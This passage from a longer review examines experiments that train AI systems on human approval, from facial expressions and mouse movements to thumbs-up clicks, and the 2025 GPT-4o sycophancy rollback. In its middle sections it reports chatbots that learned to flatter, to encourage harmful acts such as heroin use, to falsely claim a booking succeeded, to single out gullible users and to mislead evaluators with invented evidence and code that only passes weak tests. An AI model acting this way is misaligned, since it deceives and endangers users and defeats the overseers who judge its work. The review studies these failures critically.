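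The experiment's setup made even this weak result easier to get. The network processed faces only from moments when the visitor had pressed a key, so it never had to distinguish smiles related to the agent from unrelated ones. Nobody watched the new agents play, so no one's face could respond to what the agents had learned.

The game's score was also an imperfect measure. Partway through, many visitors began teaching Mario to collect mushrooms, which earned no points. Scores fell even when the agent learned from the real key presses, partly because it was learning this unscored behavior.

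### Inferring what an observer wants

EMPATHIC, a framework by Cui and colleagues, uses people's reactions as evidence about what they want rather than as something for the agent to maximise.

The researchers first needed examples of facial reactions to known rewards. They had 17 people, mostly computer science students, watch the taxi in their driving game, which sometimes pursued passengers and sometimes steered into roadblocks or parked cars. Each participant started with $12 in poker chips and paid $4 to lease the taxi for each of three sessions. They gained or lost a dollar for each point the taxi gained or lost (+6 for a passenger, −1 for a roadblock and −5 for a parked car), and exchanged their remaining chips for a gift card. A neural network learned to estimate from their facial expressions and head movements which of the three rewards had just occurred.

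The agent uses these estimates to work out which objects the observer values. The three rewards can be assigned to the three kinds of object in six ways. Suppose the agent starts with no preference among these assignments and hits a parked car. From the observer's face, the network estimates a 20% chance that the car was worth +6, a 30% chance of −1 and a 50% chance of −5. Each value fits two assignments, which split its probability equally, so the three pairs now have probabilities of 10%, 15% and 25% per assignment. After every such event, the agent updates the probabilities and then pursues the kind of object with the highest reward under the most likely assignment.

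In live tests with ten new people, the taxi did better than a random policy in nine sessions. The most likely assignment at the end led to the best behaviour in seven, but the agent became confident of such an assignment in only three. Because of the pandemic, the researchers ran the tests informally, recruiting friends and holding the sessions in their own homes, without paying participants or letting them practise the game first.

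The payment had made the observers care about the result that the researchers used as a label. Without the payment, an observer might enjoy a crash because it is funny, and the network would learn to associate delighted faces with a reward of −5. The network in the live sessions had been trained on paid observers, but nothing guaranteed that the new observers wanted the taxi to pick up passengers. Cui and colleagues suspect that this made their results worse. The new observers were the researchers' friends, though, and probably wanted the experiment to succeed, which strangers might not.

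Payment can only align reactions with results that people can see, such as a crash. It would not help with a chatbot's unnoticed errors.

The researchers also tried the network on a robot arm that sorted cans into a recycling bin. Fourteen of the original participants watched the arm perform fixed movements, and the network scored each movement by how positive their faces looked. When the scores were averaged across observers, the network's ranking of eight movements agreed fairly well with the ranking by true results. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones, was 0.70 (p = 0.034). This suggests the link between faces and outcomes carried over to another task. But the network had already been trained on these observers' faces, and the robot did not learn from the scores.

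Smiles were common in the taxi recordings but had no strong link with good or bad events, so an agent rewarded for smiles alone would have learned little about driving. Nods tended to follow good events and frowns bad ones, typically by about a second and a half.

### Sketches, jokes and predicted smiles

In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) tried to use people's facial expressions to improve Sketch RNN, a model that draws common objects stroke by stroke. Their web app showed people the model's sketches and filmed their faces, and software measured expressions such as amusement, contentment and sadness relative to each viewer's average. The researchers chose sketches because early tests had shown that people's faces reacted to them. A smile is also a more reasonable measure of whether a drawing is amusing than of whether an answer is correct.

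Li and colleagues mention two projects in which a robot adjusted its humour based on the audience's laughter and smiles. They also describe a robot tutor that Gordon and colleagues tested with 34 preschool children over two months. Its reward combined how positive and how engaged the children's faces appeared, and it learned to motivate each child differently. This reward is further from a tutor's goal than laughter is from a comedian's, since a funny distraction could raise both parts of the score without teaching the children any new words.

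*Affect-based intrinsic rewards for learning general representations* (2019), by Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor, came closer to Hibbard's idea. According to Cui and colleagues, Zadok's team modelled how likely people were to smile while demonstrating a task, then steered an agent towards behaviour with more predicted smiles, which improved its exploration. Because the reward came from predictions, the agent could not earn it by changing a person. It could still have favoured unusual situations in which the model wrongly predicted a smile.

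### Mouse movements and reading time

In 2026 Chang and colleagues also used their predictions from gaze and mouse movements to train language models. The predictor's reported accuracy of 64%, up from 55% with text alone, is probably an overestimate. The researchers used all their data to pick the 50 most useful features before setting some aside for testing, which may also have inflated the Bonn result. Without that selection, accuracy was 61%. Just 27 workers completed 80% of the tasks, so a random split would also have tested the predictor on people whose data it had been trained on.

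Eight small language models first learned to imitate a collection of chatbot answers, then learned from preferences by direct preference optimisation. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated on a ten-point scale how much the second step had improved each model's answers.

| Source of the preferences | Average gain in quality |
|---|---|
| Workers' stated preferences | 0.11 |
| Predictions from text | 0.12 |
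| Predictions using gaze | 0.11 |
| Predictions using gaze and mouse | 0.19 |
| Predictions using mouse | 0.35 |

Each gain has a standard error of about 0.05, so the increase from 0.12 for text to 0.35 looks real, but it came from using mouse data without gaze data. The most accurate predictor used both and produced a gain of only 0.19, which is hard to distinguish from the gain for text. Chang and colleagues suspect that the language models had picked up noise in the gaze data.

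Oddly, predicted preferences worked better than the workers' real ones. The researchers explain that each prediction comes with a confidence level, so training can concentrate on the clearest cases. But the text-based predictions also had confidence levels, so this does not explain why the mouse helped.

The judge had no access to the mouse movements, so its scores are some evidence that the training improved the answers themselves. In a small check with 30 questions, human raters also preferred a model trained with gaze and mouse data to one trained with text-based predictions. They did not rate the version trained with mouse data alone, which had the largest gain.

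The predictor relied heavily on how long people spent on an answer and how far they read. Chang and colleagues assume that people spend longer on answers they like. This fits their data on average, but people also slow down when a text is difficult. Other researchers have used gaze to control how easy generated text is to read. Someone who asks when a museum closes may leave after reading one line of a good answer but search every paragraph of a bad one.

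Unlike ordinary users, the workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic and compare two answers side by side, so stopping early was more likely to mean they disliked an answer. Some of the mouse data came simply from scrolling through longer texts.

Researchers could separate approval from difficulty by giving people the same information in a clear version and a convoluted one. If the predictor scored the convoluted version higher because people took longer to read it, it would be rewarding difficulty. A chatbot trained heavily on that score could learn to put the answer in the last paragraph. This did not happen in the experiment, where training on mouse data made answers about 11% shorter.

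### How much pressure these systems faced

The systems that learned from facial expressions had little chance to exploit them. The Mario agents barely learned to play, and the taxi chose among six ways of assigning rewards to objects, none of which involved changing the observer. The robot tutor had more influence because it spent two months with young children, but it chose among ways to motivate them and could not invent new ones as freely as a modern chatbot can.

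Chang and colleagues' language models had that freedom, but they trained for one round on a fixed set of answers. Their reward model can't score an answer without data on how people moved the mouse over it, so the language models couldn't generate thousands of new answers and search for those that kept people reading. The researchers list this requirement as a limitation because each new round needs more human readers, but it is also a safeguard. A company could remove it by training another model to predict mouse movements from the text. That would be cheaper, but the language models could exploit the predictions much more easily.

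The simulated car did face enough optimisation pressure, and its proxy failed when it maximised a model of people's praise over a long enough period. This happened even though the car was far less capable than a chatbot and could not manipulate anyone. The lack of similar failures in systems trained on faces is therefore weak evidence that faces make a safe reward.

In a stronger test, researchers would reward a museum robot for visitors' smiles until its score stopped rising, and regularly quiz visitors on what they had learned. The robot would need enough freedom to find its own ways of making people smile, and the researchers could not use the quiz results to train it. If smiles kept increasing while quiz scores fell, the researchers would also see roughly how much the robot could be trained on smiles before visitors began to learn less.

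## Experiments that train language models on approval

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught simulated robots and game-playing agents without a programmed score. People with no special expertise watched pairs of short clips and chose the behaviour they preferred, and a reward model learned from their choices. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, the researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

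From that camera angle, people could not tell a false grasp from a real one, so training rewarded both. Developers later used the same method to train chatbots, with people judging written answers instead of clips. It is much harder to give readers a cue like the white lines when they have to judge whether a sentence is true.

### What raters and reward models favour

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The chatbots praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. All three developers had used human feedback in training, so the researchers looked for a cause in that feedback.

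"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection of crowdworkers' choices between answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful they were and whether they matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices when the others were equal. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

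The researchers next optimised answers against the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. Stronger optimisation increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. They also gave the reward model a prompt in which the user explicitly asked for the truth. Best-of-n selection then produced more truthful answers than with the ordinary scores, so the reward model could identify truthful answers that it did not normally reward.

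A weakness of this analysis is that agreeing with a user is often correct. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore used a language model to judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. They used this method on HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena comes from members of the public who compare two models' answers to their own questions, and Community Alignment comes from annotators in five countries. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

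| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In many pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. When one was more agreeable, people chose it about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Some of the narrower categories may contain only a little over 100 comparisons, so a gap of two or three points could be chance. The 23-point gap in Chatbot Arena is less likely to be. Its voters are also the most similar to people who click thumbs-up in a chatbot, because they judge answers to their own questions.

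Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches flattery because people generally prefer agreement. That is fair, but a weak preference can still have a large effect under strong optimisation. Suppose the original model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and agreement raises an answer's chance of winning a comparison from 50% to 56%, a reward gap of 0.24. Under the RLHF formula described earlier, the model would agree 35% of the time after training at strength β = 1 and about 83% of the time at β = 10.

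### Training on simulated thumbs-up clicks

Preference data show what training could reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) used a small-scale setup with simulated users to study what a chatbot learns when developers train it on its own users' reactions.

1. The chatbot, a small model called Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had already had safety training, talked to users played by other language models.
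2. The model playing the user rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up clicks and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down clicks. They ignored the rest, as most real users never click.
4. A method called Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, made the chatbot more likely to write the first kind of reply and less likely to write the second.
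5. The updated chatbot held new conversations, and the process continued until the ratings stopped rising.

The researchers derived the clicks from ratings because the models playing users were bad at following instructions to click only occasionally. As a result, a sixteenth of conversations got a thumbs-down however well the chatbot behaved, so there was always negative feedback to train against.

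| Setting | Simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to do something harmful and rates encouragement highly | To encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket or table and can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Is unsure about a harmful action, and enjoys it if they go ahead | To leave out the risks and encourage the action |
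| Politics | Asks a question that hints at their own view | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Before training, the chatbot behaved well almost everywhere except in some advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The trained chatbot told a chef who had survived an overdose that a small hit of heroin before a critic's visit was a great idea. It told a transplant patient that missing one dose of medication probably wouldn't matter much. In one booking conversation, it said it had reserved a table even though the restaurant's system was down and the error message included an instruction not to give false information.

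These cases go wrong for different reasons. The chef gets the answer he was hoping for, so his feedback accurately reflects what pleases him. The couple are pleased because they falsely believe they have a reservation, so better information about the booking would correct their rating but not the chef's.

### Finding the users who reward bad advice

In the first therapy experiments, every simulated user rewarded encouragement, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore reduced the share of such users to 2%, and the other 98% rewarded sound advice. Each conversation began with notes about the user, as if the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. The notes described the 2% as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to treat everyone else well.

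In one pair of test conversations, a restaurant owner called Mateo asked for help with his anger. The chatbot offered to explore the causes when the notes described him as open to feedback, but blamed his staff and family and told him to assert his dominance when they described him as easily influenced.

Even such a small group can matter. Suppose, for example, that the 2% rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 5, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and sound advice 7.

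| Chatbot's behaviour | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 |
| Gives everyone sound advice | 6.96 |
| Encourages only the 2% | 7.04 |

A developer watching the average would hardly notice the difference between the last two rows. But the 9s would all fall in the best-rated sixteenth of conversations. The 2% would supply almost a third of the thumbs-up clicks, so they would influence training far out of proportion to their number.

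In a further experiment, the notes didn't mention gullibility. Half the users rewarded bad advice, and the notes differed only in saying that these users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to use the colour to tell them apart. When it had only subtle differences in the conversation to go on, it made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded this and in 20% of conversations with the others. The chatbot's uncertainty therefore doesn't protect the other users, because it sometimes mistakes them for users who reward harmful behaviour.

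Paid annotators are harder to target because a model usually has no information about them, but chatbots increasingly have a lot of information about their users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a profile of the user directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The experiment did not involve training on users' feedback, but it shows that existing models respond to information about the user.

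### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to get the benefits of user feedback without the harm. The first was to mix examples from public safety datasets into every round of training. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data.

Adding safety data did improve the therapy chatbot's test results. On a public test of sycophantic answers, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.14 and the therapy chatbot with added safety data scored 0.06. The chatbot that exploited only 2% of users scored 0.13 without any added data. Such tests use general questions, so they seldom include the users or situations that trigger the behaviour. A developer relying on them would have concluded that both chatbots were slightly safer than the original.

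The second method used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations in which the chatbot behaved harmfully, and then trained the chatbot on the rest. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well everywhere. In the booking conversations, it stopped the chatbot from lying about reservations, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead. One user who wanted a weekend pass to a film festival mentioned being a little worried about reading subtitles. After the booking tool failed, the chatbot suggested trying a shorter film first and did not mention the failure.

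The filter removed one way of hiding the error, but users still gave lower ratings when they heard that a booking had failed, so training still rewarded hiding it. The new behaviour is also harder to detect, because the same suggestion could be good advice from a chatbot whose booking tool was working.

### What simulated users can show

Simulated users gave all the ratings in these experiments, and the simulations were artificial in ways that favoured bad behaviour. The booking tool always failed, and simulated users who took a harmful action always enjoyed it. In therapy talk, the researchers instructed the models playing vulnerable users to reward support for harmful plans. The result therefore doesn't show how many real people would reward such support.

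The researchers reply that only a few users need to reward harmful answers. If the chatbot can identify those users, it can learn through training to exploit them, even when almost everyone else gives good feedback. The experiments support that claim well. They also show that a safety-trained model can quickly abandon its good behaviour, and nobody could have learned this from the instructions given to the simulated users.

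Testing this on real people would mean repeatedly giving them a chatbot that might encourage addiction or violence. To answer part of the question more safely, researchers could have a chatbot arrange harmless tasks for volunteers, make some of the tasks fail, and train the chatbot on the volunteers' clicks to see whether it learned to hide failures. The public release and withdrawal of an overly flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 provide evidence from real users, but without experimental control.

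### Feedback after the consequences

The simulated users also left before they could discover what had gone wrong. Someone who wrongly believes they have a reservation will rate the chat highly, then give it a low rating after arriving at the restaurant. *RLHS* (2025) proposes a way to collect the second rating without waiting for the real outcome. Its method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows evaluators a simulated outcome of the advice before they rate it.

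In three simulated consulting tasks and in experiments with people, this method served users better than RLHF with immediate feedback, and satisfaction remained high. It is a promising way to discourage the lie about the booking, because the lie no longer gets a high rating once the evaluator sees that there is no table. It also avoids the long delay that makes later well-being hard to use as a training score.

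The method depends on the accuracy of the simulation, however. If a language model simulates the result of bad medical advice and makes the same mistake as the chatbot, the evaluator will see a healthy patient and reward the error. The paper acknowledges that a simple query may not capture long chains of cause and effect. Some errors, such as a false date for a painting, have no visible consequences, so even an accurate simulation would not reveal them.

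### Answers that convince people who can't check them

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people judged the work of language models before and after the models were trained. In one task, the models answered questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for one. In the other, they wrote computer programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

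The researchers trained the story model with two reward models, one trained on judgements of arguments about stories and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people usually wrote only a few simple tests.

| Change after training | Stories, specialised reward model | Stories, general reward model | Programs |
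|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers people approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Share of answers that were correct | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |
| Share of judgements that were wrong | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers people approved | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

When the model was trained with the specialised reward model, people judged its answers less accurately than chance. They used the full three minutes for both the original and trained models, so they were not trying less hard. The trained model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, such as economic statistics. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests.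 The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the first test an evaluator tried.

The researchers also trained models with rewards for answers that were actually correct. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the faulty reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the wrong answers convincing.

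### A dispute about the story experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems, which they reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. Carroll had also co-led the experiments with simulated users, so at least one of the critics did not doubt the general risk.

The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), but the code cut them to 482 tokens during training. In about 87% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, so it could not check the answer against the story. Sounding convincing was therefore almost the only way for the model being trained to earn a higher reward. When the critics reproduced the original training, the model answered with the same letter about 98%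 of the time.

They then retrained one of the three setups, the story model with the general reward model. They replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, let it reason before answering, and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story seems to have made the main difference. The critics note that accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, but the original claim was that approval rises without much change in correctness.

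Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately and that this was realistic, because people often can't check long documents. Their paper had not mentioned this choice and had described the training as standard practice. Chandna and colleagues are right that the story results are little evidence of what happens when a developer gives both models the information they need. But they did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. The flaw was less severe in the programming experiment, where shortened prompts affected about a third of the problems, but that result is also less secure than it first appeared.

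Although the experiment was flawed, it is still informative about training chatbots on user ratings. A museum visitor who rates an answer without knowing the painting's history is much like a reward model without access to the story. Developers who train a chatbot on such ratings repeat the condition under which the experiment's model learned to sound convincing.

### Helping the raters

The obvious remedy is to give raters more information, time or expertise. The full-story experiment shows how much it can help to give the rater more information, although that rater was a reward model rather than a person. The people judging the programs had relevant training and could run the code, but training the model on approval still led them to approve more wrong programs. So expertise is not enough if raters only have time to write a few tests.

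Researchers have proposed using AI systems to help human evaluators by criticising answers, writing better tests, debating each other or dividing a task into smaller parts. Wen and colleagues note that most studies did not test these methods on subtle, misleading errors. A critic that finds only obvious mistakes could make matters worse if training then favoured the errors it misses.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. A detector of this kind had achieved an AUC of 0.993 on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. On the model trained with RLHF, it did little better than guessing. A model can write misleading programs without planning to mislead anyone, so there may have been no such plan to detect.

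When developers replace human raters with AI judges, the judge's instructions can affect how sycophantic the trained model becomes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values that sound desirable, such as empathy and social harmony, but tend to make an AI judge favour sycophancy. They trained one small model with judge instructions that emphasised these values and another with instructions that played them down. After 1,000 steps, the first model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than the second. The effect is modest, especially as the researchers had searched for values likely to produce it. Values they picked at random had effects in both directions.

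### Making models warmer

Empathy can also affect accuracy when there is no rater. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), later published in *Nature*, researchers at Oxford had a language model rewrite the chatbot's replies in about 1,600 real conversations more warmly while keeping the same content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

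*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports in its final results that models trained to be warm made more errors than the original models on all four sets of questions, which covered medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The average increase ranged from 4.9 percentage points for general knowledge to 8.6 for medicine. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages. The gap between the warm and original models widened when users revealed certain feelings or beliefs.

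| User's message | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 points |
| Question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| Question and a false belief | 11 points |
| Question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The researchers also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models made about as many errors as the originals or fewer, so further training alone did not cause the loss of accuracy. The warm models mostly kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem.

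The researchers defined warmth to include validating language as well as empathy and informality, so some of the extra agreement may come from teaching models to validate people. The result would be just as relevant to chatbots whose developers want the same combination, but it leaves open whether a model could learn a friendly tone without the validation. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people's judgement of a quarrel depended on whether the reply endorsed their behaviour, not on how warm it sounded.

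This study did not train models on ratings, so it does not directly test Goodhart's law. But it suggests that if raters prefer friendly answers, a model trained on their ratings may become less accurate as it becomes friendlier, even if no rater ever rewards a false statement.

### Training models to resist pressure

Developers can also target sycophancy directly by training a model to keep its answer when a user objects. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six models from 2024 and 2025, all since replaced by newer ones, whether hotel reviews were genuine, then contradicted each answer. The models abandoned a correct answer in 19% of cases on average and corrected a wrong one in 6%. Those figures imply that accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points, but the paper reports an average fall of 6.3, so the size of the effect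 is uncertain.

However, a chatbot that never changes its answers won't accept valid corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) separately measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user suggested a wrong one without evidence, and how often it corrected a wrong answer after receiving a relevant passage.

One experiment used direct preference optimisation to train four small open models, each on four sets of questions. The results for Llama-3.1-8B on the set that asked it to check factual claims show the problem clearly.

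| Training goal | Gives up correct answers under pressure | Corrects wrong answers after a reference note | Corrects wrong answers when the user states the same evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist pressure | −32.9 points | −53.7 points | −48.9 points |
| Accept evidence | +4.2 points | −12.5 points | +9.1 points |
| Both | −26.4 points | +0.9 points | +9.7 points |

Training the model only to resist pressure made it much more stubborn about evidence than about empty objections. Training it both to resist pressure and to accept evidence worked well here, but did not improve both behaviours together in seven of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Training only to resist pressure improved resistance in 12 combinations, but in nine of those the model became worse at accepting at least one of the two forms of evidence, sometimes by only a few points.

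Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components are involved in both kinds of changed answer, which may make the two behaviours hard to separate. Adjusting the model's internal activity to try to separate them brought modest improvements, which varied between models. Much larger models may not have the same difficulty, but developers can easily check for it. Any test that rewards a chatbot for standing firm should also include cases where the user is right.

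The same tests would detect a chatbot that had just learned to recognise a familiar objection. If it resists "Are you sure?" but gives in when a user mentions being a doctor, training has only taught it to resist that phrase. Evaluators can vary who makes the claim and how confidently, while keeping the evidence the same.

### From better ratings to loss of control

Wen and colleagues warn of a greater danger, that RLHF, which developers use to keep AI systems under control, might instead deceive people into believing they are in control. They cite *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by Paul Christiano, whose 2017 experiment produced the false grasp. They add that future systems might become better at misleading people, who could then lose control without knowing it.

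Chandna and colleagues agree that the risk is plausible, especially for future models, but they doubt that the story and programming experiments show much about whether ordinary RLHF with paid annotators teaches models to mislead people. They worry more about training on users' own feedback, which they say has already caused the problem in real products.

The experiments are good evidence that training can teach a model to mislead people, but not that people will lose control of it. A small chatbot learned to lie about a restaurant booking because the lie earned better ratings, and it found a subtler method when a filter blocked the lie. But it had no opportunity to seize control of anything, so the experiment did not test whether it would try. The retrained story model is evidence that the outcome also depends on what the grader can see. When both the model and its grader had the full story,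 the model earned more reward by answering correctly.

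## What happened in products used by the public

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT's users, who numbered about 500 million each week.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI explained the failure in two posts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* came out within days and attributed the failure to too much focus on "short-term feedback". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* followed on 2 May 2025 with more detail.

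OpenAI trains its chatbots by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which cover matters such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. For this update it added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier chats, gave it fresher data and made other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company then took these steps:

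1. It ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy.
2. It gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how different groups of users respond to different versions. They seemed to like it.
3. It asked expert testers to try the model. Some said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not told them to look for sycophancy.
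4. It released the model on 24 and 25 April, giving the users' positive response more weight than the testers' unease.
5. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage.
6. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The problem went beyond compliments. OpenAI writes that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

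The A/B test was a weak check because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the training. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers and how much people use the product. If users rate flattering answers highly in training, they will do so in the test as well.

OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. For example, suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the two signals are added, the flattering answer gets the higher total, 1.6 to 1.3.

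| Weight on the thumbs signal | Honest answer's total | Flattering answer's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.76 |

In this example, the thumbs signal does no visible harm at a weight of 10%, but at 30% training favours the flattering answer, even though the honest one still scores higher on the primary signal. OpenAI has not published its real weights, so nobody outside the company can tell how close the earlier models were to the point where training starts to favour flattery.

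### What the company's account proves

The two posts show that OpenAI rewarded a model for thumbs-up clicks, saw good results from users, and released the model, which it soon judged to be bad for them, but they don't establish that the clicks caused the sycophancy. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It writes that each of the changes "may have played a part", that user feedback probably amplified the shift, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

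The posts are also unclear about what was new. In the earlier one, OpenAI describes thumbs clicks as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models, and in the later one it calls them an additional reward signal that came with this update. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the clicks in some other way, but OpenAI does not explain this. Retellings often leave out the company's caution. For example, *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI attributed the problem specifically to overtraining on users' thumbs reactions.

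OpenAI could have tested the explanation by training four versions of the model, one with the thumbs reward, one with the memory changes, one with both, and one with neither. The thumbs reward would be the likely cause if only the two versions trained with it flattered people, and the combination would be if only the version with both changes did. The posts don't report such a comparison.

Only OpenAI has the data, so outsiders have to rely on its account. Its admissions are fairly credible, since a company has little reason to falsely claim that it overruled its own testers. Its explanation of the cause deserves less confidence, because the company wrote it within a week and nobody else could check it.

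OpenAI had better evidence for the cause of a later mishap. Starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, its models mentioned goblins and gremlins far too often, especially for users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. According to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*, the company compared answers from training that contained such words with answers that did not, and found that one reward signal gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* adds that the company removed this signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor.

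That comparison links the behaviour to a particular reward, while the 2025 account does not establish such a link for thumbs clicks. Mentions of goblins are easy to count, but to run the same check for flattery, OpenAI would have to decide which praise was undeserved.

### Promises and later measurements

After the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates. It planned to weight long-term satisfaction more heavily when using feedback, which would help with advice that people come to regret but not with errors they never discover.

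In OpenAI's August 2025 safety report for GPT-5, GPT-4o scored 0.145 on a test of sycophancy and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. Early measurements of real conversations showed sycophancy falling by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. But many users disliked GPT-5's manner, and OpenAI soon gave paying users access to GPT-4o again and made GPT-5 warmer. It said its internal tests found no increase in sycophancy. Those users may have missed many things besides flattery, but their complaints show that a company can face commercial pressure to restore a model that scored worse than its replacement on the company's own test.

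Anthropic reported in December 2025 that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on tests of sycophancy and encouragement of users' delusions. It has also released Petri, a tool that lets outsiders run similar automated tests. The two companies' percentages are not comparable because each company chose its own conversations and definition. In both cases, a language model did much of the grading.

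Outside researchers find less change across the industry than these figures might suggest. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to rate chatbots' answers for agreement and flattery, on scales where 5 meant neither criticism nor flattery. The average across 30 tasks was above 5 on both scales, and newer models showed no substantial trend towards more sycophancy. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compared successive Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini models on 500 prompts. The three families converged on similar levels of complimenting the user, but the ChatGPT models' personality changed more over time than the others'.

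### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Meta published a much more detailed account of training on users' reactions in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The company trained versions of its Meta AI chatbot to earn "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can add to a reply by pressing and holding it. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart.

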